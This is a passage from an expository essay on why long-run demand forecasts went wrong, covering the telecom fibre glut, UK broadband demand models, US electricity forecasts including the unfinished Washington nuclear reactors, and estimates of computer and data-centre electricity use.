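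*0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ = 4.0*

This matches Odlyzko's estimate, although Internet traffic alone would have grown 16-fold.

Carriers increased their fibre mileage by only slightly more than demand grew. If each fibre had carried as much in 2001 as in 1997, the new cable would not have looked excessive. Most of the glut in potential capacity came from the hundredfold improvement in transmission, which cut the amount of fibre needed for each unit of traffic. Odlyzko wrote in *What caused the telecom crash*, "Technology successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans". In the per-user formula, anyone who planned fibre routes without allowing for this improvement overestimated resource per unit of use by a factor of up to 100.

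Potential capacity is what a cable could carry if its owner lit every fibre and used every channel (colour of light) in each one. Lit capacity is what the equipment installed at the ends can carry, and actual traffic is lower than that. The research firm TeleGeography estimated in about 2003 that carriers used 10% of the fibres in their long-distance cables and 10% of the channels in those fibres, so they had lit about 1% of the potential capacity. Laser Focus World gives TeleGeography's estimates for several routes, in terabits (thousands of gigabits) a second.

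| Route | Lit | Potential | Share lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into Chicago | 23 | 1,800 | 1.3% |
| Within Asia | 1.1 | 30.6 | 4% |
| North to South America | 0.28 | 4.9 | 6% |
| Across the Pacific | 1.3 | 7.0 | 19% |
| Across the Atlantic | 2.7 | 12.3 | 22% |

Carriers could leave nearly all their fibre unused without having wasted nearly all their money. Most of the cost of a land route is for rights of way and digging, so a company that has opened a trench may as well install a cable with hundreds of fibres. It can then buy the expensive equipment for the ends one channel at a time. Dreazen's figure of 2.7% of American fibre in use therefore does not mean that carriers had bought 37 times the equipment they needed.

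Lit capacity was also underused, though less so. RHK estimated that traffic filled 5 to 15% of the Internet backbone capacity that carriers had fully equipped. Some of this slack was deliberate, because networks need spare lines for breakdowns and work badly when full. Some existed because about 40 companies ran backbones, often along the same routes.

A few people denied that there was a glut. In 2001 the consulting firm TeleChoice found that over 63% of fibre routes between major American cities were at or near capacity (*Is Fiber Glut Real?*, 2001). An owner can light a spare fibre much faster than it can dig a trench, so unlit fibre matters to anyone planning a new cable, though TeleChoice's supporters argued that it should not count. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* makes a better case against a glut. Carriers often swapped or leased fibre, so several could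 report the same route as their own. The study found too many networks when it counted these shared miles, but not when it counted only the miles each company owned.

The losses were huge. The *Economist* quoted an estimate by Odlyzko that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). Stock market losses were larger. Between March 2000 and September 2001, shares in communications equipment makers fell by 86%, or $793 billion, and those in long-distance companies by 65%, or $113 billion, according to the Dallas Fed. Powell (2002), the chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, spoke of nearly 500,000 lost jobs and a reported $2 trillion of lost market value. These figures overlap, and they mix money spent on idle cable with falls in inflated share prices.

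Bad traffic forecasts were only one cause of the boom and bust. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) call the market forecasts highly inaccurate, but argue that the boom and bust make sense only when changes in technology and regulation are considered. WorldCom also had over $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities. Telecommunications companies' total revenue was still rising after the crash, but bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of two years, to about an eighth of their earlier level, and most long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy.

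Global Crossing, which built a cable across the Atlantic, went bankrupt even though demand grew about as fast as it had first expected. Its original business plan assumed that demand would double each year and that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. But many competitors, encouraged by the claims of much higher growth, managed to build anyway. Global Crossing's expansion on land added to its troubles. Other companies later used some of what the boom had left in the ground, especially the empty ducts.

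### How much bandwidth a household needs

Forecasts of home broadband needs do start from users. The consultancy Communications Chambers built a model of British households for the Broadband Stakeholder Group, which advises the government, and described it in *Forecasting domestic UK broadband demand, 2013-2023* (2013). The model estimates which applications people in a home will use at the same time and how much bandwidth each needs. The firm wrote that it knew of no earlier public model of this kind.

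The median household needed 8 megabits a second in 2013, according to the model, and would need 12 in 2018 and 19 in 2023. The 1% of households with the heaviest use would need 35 to 39. Household size mattered most, as IP Carrier (2013) pointed out. Someone living alone would need only about 5 megabits a second in 2023, with short periods at 8 to 10. The median also left out each household's busiest four minutes of the month, so the model assumed people would put up with a brief slowdown.

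These numbers work out to growth of only 9% a year, because the model forecasts peak use. If a family watches one film every evening instead of one a week, it downloads seven times as much, but its peak stays the same. The peak rises only when more people use the connection at once or when an application needs more bandwidth.

The forecast mattered because governments were deciding how fast a network to pay for. Britain was spending £1.2 billion to make speeds of at least 25 megabits a second available to 95% of people by 2017, according to ISPreview's *BSG Claims UK Homes to Only Need 19Mbps Broadband Speeds by 2023* (2013). If the model was right, 25 megabits a second would still be enough for the median household in 2023. A similar model for Australia put the median household's demand at 15 megabits a second in 2023 and fed into the government's cost-benefit analysis of its national network.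 Crikey objected that what a network must support differs from what people might want or what a faster network might encourage.

Other forecasts were much higher. Dialogic's *Fast Forward* (2014) forecast that the average user would need a subscription of about 165 megabits a second by 2020. The consultancy WIK, working for the British regulator Ofcom, forecast that 82% of British households would need at least 300 megabits a second in 2025 and 40% would need at least a gigabit (1,000 megabits), according to Communications Chambers' *Examining WIK's bandwidth demand forecast*.

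These forecasts can't all be close to the truth. Extending the Communications Chambers median by two years at its own growth rate gives about 23 megabits a second in 2025. WIK's median for that year must be at least 300, which is 13 times as much. At least one of the two must therefore be off by a factor of 3.6 or more, since 3.6 times 3.6 is about 13. Both forecasts covered the same country's households, only two years apart, so starting from users did not prevent a large error.

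Much of the disagreement is probably about how long people are willing to wait. Dialogic's model accounts for how quickly each kind of traffic must arrive. A 50-gigabyte download takes almost six hours at 19 megabits a second, 40 minutes at 165 and under seven minutes at a gigabit. Video matters a great deal at low speeds, because a single stream of 25 megabits a second would exceed the median that Communications Chambers forecast for 2023. It matters much less at high speeds, because a household would have to watch 40 such streams at once to fill a gigabit line.

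Outcomes up to 2025 and 2026 settle the question less clearly than they did for backbone traffic, because nobody can directly observe how much bandwidth households need. The speeds they buy are a poor measure of need because people pay for quick responses. Odlyzko noted that people bought fast computers and left them idle over 99% of the time. We can't tell from sales alone whether a family with a gigabit line seldom uses more than 19 megabits a second or values the few minutes when it does.

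Monthly traffic does not show the peak either, and Cisco's fixed-line forecasts were mainly about monthly traffic. For example, Cisco expected video to make up 80% of consumer Internet traffic in 2019. Even if that share was exactly right, it would not show whether a household needed 19 megabits a second or 300.

Volume is more useful for planning a backbone, where the peaks of different households partly even out. In about 2002, customers with cable or telephone-line broadband each averaged only about 10 kilobits a second over the day. Odlyzko calculated that an Internet provider could allow for twice that average for about $3 a month per customer.

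## Electricity: when use per customer stopped rising

American electricity planners made large overestimates even though they had decades of steady data, whereas the people who overestimated Internet traffic were extending two unusual years. Electricity use had roughly doubled every ten years since 1940, and in the early 1970s utilities were ordering power stations on the assumption that it would keep doubling. Growth then fell to less than a third of its old rate, mostly because use per customer grew more slowly.

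### Doubling every decade

The growth rates below, in percent a year, come from the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, which covers American energy use up to the early 1980s.

| Period | Electricity | All energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–40 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 1940–50 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| 1950–60 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| 1960–73 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 1973–83 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

At 7% a year, demand doubles in about ten years, since 1.07¹⁰ is 1.97. A utility that expected this growth had to add as much capacity in the next decade as it already had, and twice that amount in the decade after.

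Planners had little reason to doubt the trend. According to the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, household use fell in only one year between 1920 and 1970, by 1% in 1933. Industry cut its use by 23% between 1929 and 1932, but by 1936 it was using more than before the Depression.

The methods were often simple. In the Pacific Northwest, forecasters assumed that the growth rate of the last two or three years would continue, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. A 1962 report by the Atomic Energy Commission also extended past growth, and Craig and colleagues describe it as designed to sell nuclear plants.

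Forecasts of electricity and total energy need to be scored separately because the two grew at very different rates. Dupree and West's forecast, for instance, was for total primary energy, which includes petrol for cars and gas for heating as well as the fuel that power stations burn.

### Customers and use per customer

Electricity sales can grow because there are more customers or because each customer uses more. The table shows sales per person, calculated by dividing the sales in EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011* by the census population. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

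| Year | Population (millions) | Sales (terawatt-hours) | Kilowatt-hours per person | Household use per person (kilowatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 151 | 291 | 1,900 | 480 |
| 1960 | 179 | 688 | 3,800 | 1,120 |
| 1970 | 203 | 1,392 | 6,900 | 2,300 |
| 1980 | 227 | 2,094 | 9,200 | 3,160 |
| 1990 | 249 | 2,713 | 10,900 | 3,710 |
| 2000 | 281 | 3,421 | 12,200 | 4,240 |
| 2010 | 309 | 3,754 | 12,100 | 4,680 |

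From 1950 to 1970, electricity sales grew by 8.1% a year, of which population growth contributed 1.5% and use per person 6.6%. Over the next 30 years, sales grew by 3.0% a year, with 1.1% from population and 1.9% from use per person. Almost all of the slowdown came from use per person. Between 2000 and 2010, use per person did not grow at all. Household use per person still rose a little, but industry bought less.

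One household usually has one account, so use per customer is not quite the same as use per person. The National Academies found that use per household customer more than doubled in the 1950s. Electricity sales to households rose 2.8-fold, so the number of customers can't have grown by more than about 40%, and at least two-thirds of the growth in sales came from heavier use. The slowdown was sharper at the rural electric cooperatives, where average household use rose by over 7% a year from 1948 to 1978 and by less than 1% a year from 1978 to 2013, according to Carolina Country's *Your Power*.

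The heavier use came from a few appliances. In 1950, lighting, water heating, refrigeration and cooking made up 81% of household electricity use. Refrigerators, water heaters and televisions accounted for more than half of the increase over the next ten years. Some of this increase came from people buying an appliance for the first time, and some came from people replacing a small refrigerator with a large frost-free one that used more power.

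Use per customer reflected several adoption curves, one for each appliance. Appliances were still spreading through homes, and ownership of each would level off once most homes had one. Nearly every household already had electricity, so a planner who looked only at the number of customers would have seen a mature market with steady growth.

### After the oil embargo

Electricity sales fell slightly in 1974, from 1,713 to 1,708 terawatt-hours, after rising every year since at least 1960 (Montana Legislature, *Annual Sales of Electricity, 1960-2000*). Sales then resumed growing, but much more slowly. Household use grew by about 10% a year at the end of the 1960s, about 5% a year after the embargo, and more slowly still by the early 1980s.

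Higher prices were one cause. *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years* (Joskow, 2003) shows that total energy use per dollar of output fell fastest between 1978 and 1985, when energy was expensive. It kept falling after prices came down, though more slowly, so prices can't be the whole explanation.

Efficiency standards were another reason use per customer stopped rising. Energy used for heating homes fell by about 23% between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, although the population grew and energy turned out cheaper than forecasters had expected. Joskow thought that appliance standards, efficiency labels and building codes probably explained this. EPRINC, an energy research group, says that efficiency programmes that began in 1992 let people use more appliances without needing more electricity. Those programmes may well have helped after 2000, but the largest slowdown came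 in the 1970s, long before they existed.

The third cause was saturation, which made the standards more effective. While households are still buying their first appliances, most sales add to electricity demand. Once every home has a refrigerator, most new refrigerators replace old ones, and each sale reduces demand if the new model is more efficient.

The slowdown looks much smaller in terawatt-hours than in percentages. Annual sales rose by an average of 70 terawatt-hours a year in the 1960s and 68 a year from 1970 to 2000. Extending a straight line through 1960 and 1970 would have predicted 3,504 terawatt-hours for 2000, 2% above the actual 3,421. Growth of 7% a year from 1970 would have given about 10,600, a forecast ratio of 3.1.

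But the straight line would have been an odd choice in 1970. The yearly increase had averaged only 40 terawatt-hours in the 1950s, so the data up to then clearly curved upward. The line would also have failed once sales stopped growing in the mid-2000s.

### How the forecasts fared

Craig and colleagues compared dozens of 1970s forecasts of energy use in 2000 with actual use and found that nearly all were too high. After the oil embargo, Dupree cut the earlier forecast from 201 exajoules to 172, still 67% above the actual 103. The 1963 study by Resources for the Future was close for 1980 only because its errors cancelled out.

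Accurate price assumptions did not guarantee an accurate forecast. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast 168 exajoules for 2000 using an econometric model, which estimates from past data how demand responds to prices and incomes. Their assumed prices for oil and electricity were about right, yet the forecast was more than 60% too high. Sanstad and colleagues later found that models of this kind produced the correct figure only if energy prices were set several times higher than they actually were. They blamed the models' treatment of technology, which could not represent new equipment that people developed in response to high prices.

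The best-known accurate figure came from the physicist Amory Lovins, who described a "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy to show what was possible rather than what was likely. His total for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right. But in his scenario, energy use was falling by then and there was no nuclear power, while actual use was rising and nuclear plants supplied a substantial share.

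The most useful audit of electricity forecasts alone is by Huss, who examined utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982. Econometric methods did no better than trend extrapolation or judgement in any customer sector. This was a severe test, because the relationships in the data changed abruptly during that decade. Craig and colleagues thought econometric models worked better over short periods, before people have time to replace much of their equipment.

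Forecasting each sector separately did not prevent errors either. In 1979 a team at Resources for the Future led by Sam Schurr forecast each sector's energy use in 2000, and Joskow compared the forecasts with actual use. The figures are in quads, a unit equal to 1.055 exajoules.

| Sector | Forecast | Actual | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 22.0 | 20.5 | 1.07 |
| Commerce | 21.8 | 17.2 | 1.27 |
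| Industry | 47.4 | 32.6 | 1.45 |
| Transport | 15.6 | 26.7 | 0.58 |
| Other | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 114 | 99 | 1.15 |

The forecast total was much more accurate than Dupree and West's, partly because Schurr's team knew about the embargo and partly because the errors offset each other. Without transport, the forecast would have been 36% too high. The team expected manufacturing to grow faster than the economy, but it grew more slowly, and the most energy-hungry industries shrank as a share of manufacturing.

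In transport, the team underestimated every term of the per-user formula: vehicles per person, distance per vehicle and fuel per mile. It expected total distance to rise by 38% from 1976 to 2000, but it rose by about 150%. It also assumed that cars would average 27.5 miles per gallon, the official standard, but they averaged 22 on the road. Forecast distance was therefore about 0.55 times the actual figure, and forecast fuel per mile was 0.8 times the actual figure. Multiplying these gives 0.44, close to the 0.47 ratio of forecast to actual fuel use for passenger vehicles.

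The study did better on electricity. It projected that power stations would take 40% of primary energy, and they took 39%. Because its projection of total primary energy was too high, these shares imply that it overestimated the energy going into electricity by about 18%.

### Counting appliances

End-use models apply the per-user formula to each appliance and add up the results. To forecast demand, planners estimate how ownership will change and how quickly more efficient appliances will replace old ones.

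Growth can slow abruptly when ownership nears its ceiling. Suppose the share of homes with air conditioning rises from 20% to 95% in ten years, while the number of homes and the electricity each unit uses stay the same. Electricity use for air conditioning then grows by 17% a year. In the next ten years, ownership can rise only from 95% to 100%, which limits growth to 0.5% a year, but a forecast that extends the earlier trend would still predict 17%.

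The California Energy Commission correctly forecast slower growth, basing its forecast partly on this pattern in the Sacramento Valley. Compressor air conditioning arrived there in the 1960s and had reached nearly every home by the late 1970s. Total electricity use for home air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999.

Craig and colleagues point out that the argument could have failed. Ownership had a limit, but people could have cooled their homes more or built larger ones. An end-use model makes it easy to see when everyone has an air conditioner, but not when they have all the cooling they want.

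They also describe other weaknesses. Modelers tend to be too optimistic about new technology, which may fail in the market, or so focused on small improvements to existing equipment that they miss large changes. The models often neglect how prices and incomes affect demand. They need a lot of data, and the more detail they contain, the harder it is to find the assumptions that drive the result. An end-use model also omits appliances that haven't been invented yet, so it can be right about every appliance it lists and still underestimate total demand.

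For these reasons, many utilities combine end-use models with statistical estimates of how customers respond to prices. The California commission's record suggests that careful forecasting can work over moderate periods. When the commission reviewed its forecasts going back to 1988, it found they were generally within 5% of the state's actual peak demand and usually too high.

### Five reactors in Washington

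The most expensive case was in the Pacific Northwest. Until the 1960s, dams on the Columbia River and its tributaries supplied nearly all the region's electricity. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the federal dams, expected to run out of good dam sites by 1975. In 1968 Bonneville and its customers announced a plan for 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and more dams, at an estimated cost of $15 billion. By 1974 the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency that local public utilities had set up to build power stations, had committed to building five reactors.

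The utilities expected demand to keep growing by 7% a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). Demand grew by 4% a year in the 1970s, so by 1980 a forecast based on 7% was a third too high. By 1983 forecasters expected only 2% a year until 2000. If demand grew at that rate, the forecast based on 7% would be more than twice as high as demand by 1990.

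The regional forecast was less independent than it looked. A committee of utilities produced it by adding up its members' forecasts, and used the total to plan power stations. *Bonneville Power Administration And Rural Electrification Administration Actions And Activities* (1982), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the process. About 100 small utilities relied on Bonneville for help with their forecasts, and Bonneville sometimes prepared the whole forecast for them. Together with the industries and federal agencies that Bonneville supplied directly, these utilities made up 40% of the projected demand in 1974. Bonneville then used the committee's total to warn the same utilities of shortages.

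GAO found no sign that Bonneville had ever independently checked the methods behind the total. One possible reason is that utilities elsewhere expected similar growth. The Tennessee Valley Authority, another federal power agency, had 17 nuclear units under construction in 1978 and had deferred eight of them by 1982.

Some people did question the forecast. In January 1976 *Energy 1990*, a study for the city of Seattle, concluded that conservation could reduce the need for new plants and that people would use less electricity if it cost more. The regional utilities had assumed power was so cheap that customers would pay higher prices without using less. In July the city council voted to stay out of reactors 4 and 5. The same month, a consultant told Bonneville that conservation could cost as little as one-sixth as much as nuclear power, but Bonneville did not release the consultant's report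 until October.

By then 88 other utilities had signed contracts to pay for reactors 4 and 5 whether or not they ever produced power. A formula based each utility's obligation on its demand forecast, aiming for a share equal to 80 to 90% of the growth it expected from 1983 to the late 1980s. Bonneville had formally notified its customers in June that it would not be able to meet their future needs, and several utilities told GAO that this notice strongly influenced their decision to sign.

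The estimated cost of the five reactors rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Workers were building the plants while engineers were still designing them, and often had to redo finished work. Interest rates were very high, and the Supply System borrowed more to pay the interest on earlier loans. By March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed for reactors 4 and 5 went to interest.

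The cost of the plants also reduced the demand they were supposed to meet. Bonneville had agreed to cover the cost of reactors 1 and 2 and most of reactor 3, and it passed that cost on to its customers. Its average wholesale price rose fourfold between 1979 and 1983, and the average retail price in the region rose from 1.7 to 3.2 cents a kilowatt-hour. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco blamed these increases for slowing the growth in consumption. A forecaster who multiplied the number of customers by their past use, without considering how the new plants would affect the price, would have missed this effect.

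The Supply System cancelled reactors 4 and 5 in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal power to sign the contracts. That summer the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

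Only one of the five reactors, number 2, ever ran, and it started in 1984. Work on reactors 1 and 3 stopped when they were 65% and 76% complete. Ratepayers had by then put nearly $5 billion into them, according to the Washington Public Power Supply System, which formally ended both projects in 1994. Bonneville's customers were still paying for both in 2020, when the year's bill was $87 million.

The council estimates that the regional forecasts of the 1970s were too high by as much as 600 to 1,600 megawatts, or the output of half a reactor to one and a half reactors. That error was serious, but it explains only part of why four reactors were left unfinished. If the plants had cost what the Supply System first promised, electricity prices would have risen less, demand would probably have been higher, and the region might have needed more of the reactors.

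### Too little power

Forecasting too little demand can lead to shortages. In August 2020 a heat wave across the western United States pushed California's electricity demand above its planning targets. Together with other problems, this led grid operators to order power cuts on August 14 and 15, and nearly half a million people lost power, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Planners had underestimated peak demand during extreme weather, and a good forecast of yearly consumption would not have revealed that error.

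But blackouts can happen even when demand forecasts are too high. California also had many outages in 2000 and 2001, and critics blamed the state's Energy Commission for failing to foresee growth, though its forecasts had been slightly too high. Craig and colleagues instead point to a dry winter that cut hydroelectric imports, many power plants shutting down at the same time, and flaws in the new electricity market that some suppliers could exploit.

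### Flat years and new growth

Electricity sales almost stopped growing in the mid-2000s, rising less than 2% from 3,661 terawatt-hours in 2005 to 3,726 in 2011. Electricity use and economic output had been strongly linked for decades, and the National Academies had expected them to remain so. But from 2000 to 2025 the economy grew 2.2% a year, while electricity consumption was nearly flat for about 15 of those years.

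Forecasters were slow to adjust, and EIA's outlooks since 2005 overestimated total energy use. In its retrospective, the agency attributes this to later efficiency rules, slower economic growth after the 2008 financial crisis than it had assumed, lower demand during the pandemic, and a shift in output towards activities that need less energy. Electricity prices don't explain the errors, since they were generally close to or slightly below the projections.

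Electricity consumption is growing again. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) reports an average rise of 2.1% a year over the last five years, though part of this may be recovery from the pandemic, since the period starts in 2020. The agency projects growth of 0.9 to 1.6% a year to 2050, depending on its assumptions, with data centre servers as a major cause. Servers and electric vehicles together account for 50 to 80% of the projected growth, but would make up only 10 to 25% of total demand in 2050.

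An average per customer is a poor guide to this kind of growth. An American household used about 11,000 kilowatt-hours in 2018, according to Design News (2019). A single data centre drawing 100 megawatts around the clock uses about the same amount of electricity as 80,000 such households. A planner could correctly judge that homes have nearly all the appliances they need and still miss most of the new demand.

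Other forecasts are higher than EIA's. The consulting firm McKinsey expects electricity demand to grow about 3.5% a year until 2040. Ritchie's *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* shows that this rate is well below those of the 1950s and 1960s. But because the country now uses far more electricity, 3.5% growth would eventually add 150 to 250 terawatt-hours every year, more than it has ever sustained.

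Some regional forecasts again show growth at the old rate. In Texas, where many companies have asked to connect new data centres, forecasters expect yearly electricity demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035, growing by over 7% a year.

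## Computers and data centres: misjudging the energy each unit of use takes

A forecaster can count computers correctly and still be far wrong about their electricity use, because the total also depends on how much power each machine draws. Peter Huber and Mark Mills made this mistake in "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article published in *Forbes* in May 1999. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with the emails in which the two men argued about it.

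Huber and Mills estimated that the Internet used 290 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about 8% of the American total, and that computers of all kinds used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that "half of the electric grid" would be powering the digital economy "within the next decade", or by about 2009. They also repeated the claim that web traffic was doubling every three months.

Total electricity sales alone show that the forecast failed. Americans used about 3,300 terawatt-hours a year when the article appeared and 3,754 in 2010. Even if computers had started at 13% of the total and used all the added electricity, they would have used less than a quarter of the country's electricity in 2010, unless other uses had shrunk.

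### Rated power and actual power

Mills explained the estimate in a longer study for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which ran a labelling scheme for efficient office equipment, asked Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to look into it. In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) corrected the number of machines, their power and their hours of use behind Mills's total of 295 terawatt-hours.

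| Equipment | Units (millions) | Hours of use | Power per unit, Mills | Power per unit, corrected | Terawatt-hours, Mills | Terawatt-hours, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large web companies | 0.033 | all year | 250 kW | 19.2 kW | 72 | 5.5 |
| Web servers | 4, corrected to 0.8 | all year | 1.5 kW | 0.3 kW | 52 | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 0.01 | all year | 500 kW | about 55 kW | 43 | 4.8 |
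| Office PCs | 40 | 12 a week, corrected to 7 | 1 kW | 0.2 kW | 44 | 7.2 |
| Home PCs | 41 | 12 a week, corrected to 7 | 1 kW | 0.2 kW | 31 | 5.0 |
| Internet routers | 2 | all year | 1 kW | 0.3 kW | 16 | 4.8 |
| Local routers | 1 | all year | 1 kW | 0.05 kW | 8 | 0.4 |
| Making the equipment | 19.5 | – | 1,500 kWh each | 300 kWh each | 29 | 6.0 |
| Total | | | | | 295 | 36 |

The PC rows show typical machines. Some PCs drew more power or ran for longer, so those rows don't multiply exactly.

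The largest correction was to mainframes. Mills took the number of mainframes from an industry source that counted every computer costing over $350,000, but assumed that each one used 125 kilowatts, plus another 125 for cooling. Even without cooling, that was close to the 150 kilowatts that the laboratory's new supercomputer drew with about 600 processors. A recent IBM mainframe had a rated power of up to 6.4 kilowatts, which is the most its power supply could draw. Electronic equipment typically draws only a third to a half of its rated power, so Koomey and colleagues assumed 3.2 kilowatts. They multiplied this by four to allow for attached equipment, then added 50% for cooling, for a total of 19.2 kilowatts per mainframe.

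Mills's figure for PCs was also much higher than measurements suggested. A fast PC the laboratory tested averaged about 40 watts, and a typical monitor used about 90 when switched on. Koomey and colleagues used 200 watts, which allowed for a share of a printer and other equipment. For telephone exchanges, they multiplied the minutes of calls that American exchanges handled by the electricity one phone company used per minute.

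Most of the error was in the energy estimated per unit of use. Correcting only the power and manufacturing energy per unit lowers the total from 295 terawatt-hours to about 47. Also correcting the number of web servers and the hours of PC use lowers it to 36.

Some of the corrections were guesses. Koomey and colleagues assumed that each web server hosted five sites, and they chose seven hours of home use a week because surveys ranged from two to twelve. They called their results preliminary. But even if the true figures were double every corrected figure in the table, Mills's total would still be four times too high.

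### Mills's replies

Mills defended the estimate in emails in 1999 and before a congressional subcommittee in February 2000. Koomey reprinted the testimony and answered it point by point in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000).

One reply was that annual consumption matters, not peak power. A PC that draws 150 watts and stays on half the time uses about 660 kilowatt-hours a year, and one that draws 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week uses about 620. So Mills could have been wrong about both power and hours and still have been right about annual consumption. But Mills was estimating electricity use associated with the Internet. People mostly leave their computers on for other reasons, and the laboratory found no survey in which people averaged more than 12 hours a week online.

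Mills also said that the 1,000 watts included other network equipment that a connected PC relied on. But the calculation already listed servers and routers separately. When the laboratory's researchers examined their own network, they could find only tens of watts per PC, excluding the routers.

Mills cited a Netcraft survey that counted 4 million web servers in 1999. Koomey checked the survey's method and found that it counted each domain name as a separate server. A single machine could host many domain names, and at one Internet provider Koomey visited, each machine hosted hundreds of sites.

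Mills's fairest complaint was that the laboratory had criticised an estimate without offering its own. When Mills asked whether it believed the Internet used 1% of American electricity, Koomey refused to endorse the number and thought the question had no useful answer, because people used the same computer for the Internet, letters and accounts. The laboratory instead counted all office, telephone and network equipment, whatever people used it for, and got 86 terawatt-hours. Manufacturing the equipment added at most 21. Together they made up 3.2% of American electricity, compared with Mills's 13%.

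This full count is better evidence than the first memo because it doesn't require deciding what share of a PC belongs to the Internet. By this count, Mills was off by a factor of four rather than eight, though the two comparisons cover different sets of equipment.

Mills argued that so much new equipment must have raised electricity use. However, retail electricity sales grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by only 2.1% a year after that, when Internet use was rising fastest. This is weak evidence on its own, because growth in other uses could have slowed enough to hide the new equipment's effect. Koomey got better evidence on a visit to a California telephone exchange, where the manager told him that data traffic was doubling or quadrupling every year but the building's electricity use hadn't grown in five years.

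### From rapid growth to a plateau

Later forecasts have mostly concerned data centres, the buildings and rooms where organisations keep servers, storage and network equipment. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated the electricity use of US data centres back to 2000. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) revised the figures from 2014 onwards and extended them to 2023. Koomey co-authored both reports, which come from the Berkeley laboratory. The table converts their estimates into growth per year.

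| Period | Growth in US data-centre electricity use (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 14 |
| 2005–10 | 4 |
| 2010–14 | 1 |
| 2014–18 | 7 |
| 2018–23 | 18 |

Use was flat at about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016, so nearly all the growth in the 2014–18 row came after 2016. Worldwide, use stayed roughly flat until about 2018, according to a 2020 study by Masanet and colleagues.

During the plateau, people used data centres far more, but the equipment needed much less electricity for each task. This was partly because companies began to share servers between tasks, which saves electricity because even an idle server draws a good deal of power. If a server draws 100 watts when idle and 200 when fully busy, five servers that are each 10% busy draw 550 watts in total, while one server doing all the same work is 50% busy and draws 150. Manufacturers also reduced the power that idle servers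 draw and put more storage on each disk drive, so companies needed fewer drives.

Cooling also became more efficient. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. The American average fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023, which cut the electricity needed to run the same equipment by an eighth.

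Companies moved work from their own server rooms to cloud providers and other large data centres, which keep their servers busier and cool them more efficiently. Internal data centres' share of server electricity fell from over 60% in 2014 to about 10% in 2023.

Shehabi and colleagues (Berkeley Lab, 2016) estimated the combined effect by holding server utilisation, cooling and several other measures at their 2010 levels. They estimated that without further improvement, data centres would have needed about 620 terawatt-hours more over the decade to 2020, almost nine times what they used in all of 2014.

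Forecasters who extrapolated from data traffic tended to expect much more growth than those who counted equipment. Shehabi and colleagues put a 2015 study by Andrae and Edler in the first group. Such forecasts start from an estimate of electricity use in one year, then apply a growth rate for traffic and an assumed improvement in efficiency. If traffic grows by 30% a year while energy per unit of traffic falls by 20%, electricity use rises by only 4% a year. A forecaster who assumed that energy per unit would fall by 10% a year would expect growth of 17%, and after ten years the forecast would be more than three times actual use.

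### Why the savings could run down

Some of these savings can happen only once. A PUE can't go below 1, because a building can't use less electricity than the equipment inside it. Going from 1.4 to 1.0 would save another 29% and leave nothing more to gain from cooling. Moving work out of small server rooms can't save much more, because they now use only a tenth of server electricity. Sharing can continue only until servers are about as busy as their owners can safely make them.

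Improvements in the chips themselves have no such nearby limit, but they have slowed. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, report that the energy efficiency of computing at full speed doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 (54% a year) and every 2.6 years after that (31% a year). The slowdown began a decade before the plateau, so it can't explain why the plateau ended. Better software could make up for slower progress in chips. In one example cited in the paper, a combination of software techniques could improve a matrix multiplication program by a factor of 60,000.

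The plateau ended around 2017, when companies began installing more servers, including many with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI. GPU servers used under 2 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2017 and over 40 in 2023. Ordinary servers' use also rose, from about 30 terawatt-hours to nearly 60, so AI accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth in server electricity. The energy savings that had produced the plateau were no longer keeping pace with the growth of conventional computing either.

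### The projection for 2020

The laboratory that had corrected Mills's overestimate later underestimated data-centre electricity use. Its 2016 report, by Shehabi and colleagues, put use at 70 terawatt-hours in 2014 and projected 73 in 2020 if current trends continued. The 2024 report gives 76 terawatt-hours for 2018 and 176 for 2023. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those two years would put 2020 at about 106, for a forecast ratio of 0.69. Growth accelerated over the period, so use in 2020 was probably a little lower and the ratio a little closer to 1. The 176 is for three years after the forecast date, so comparing it with the 73 would overstate the error.

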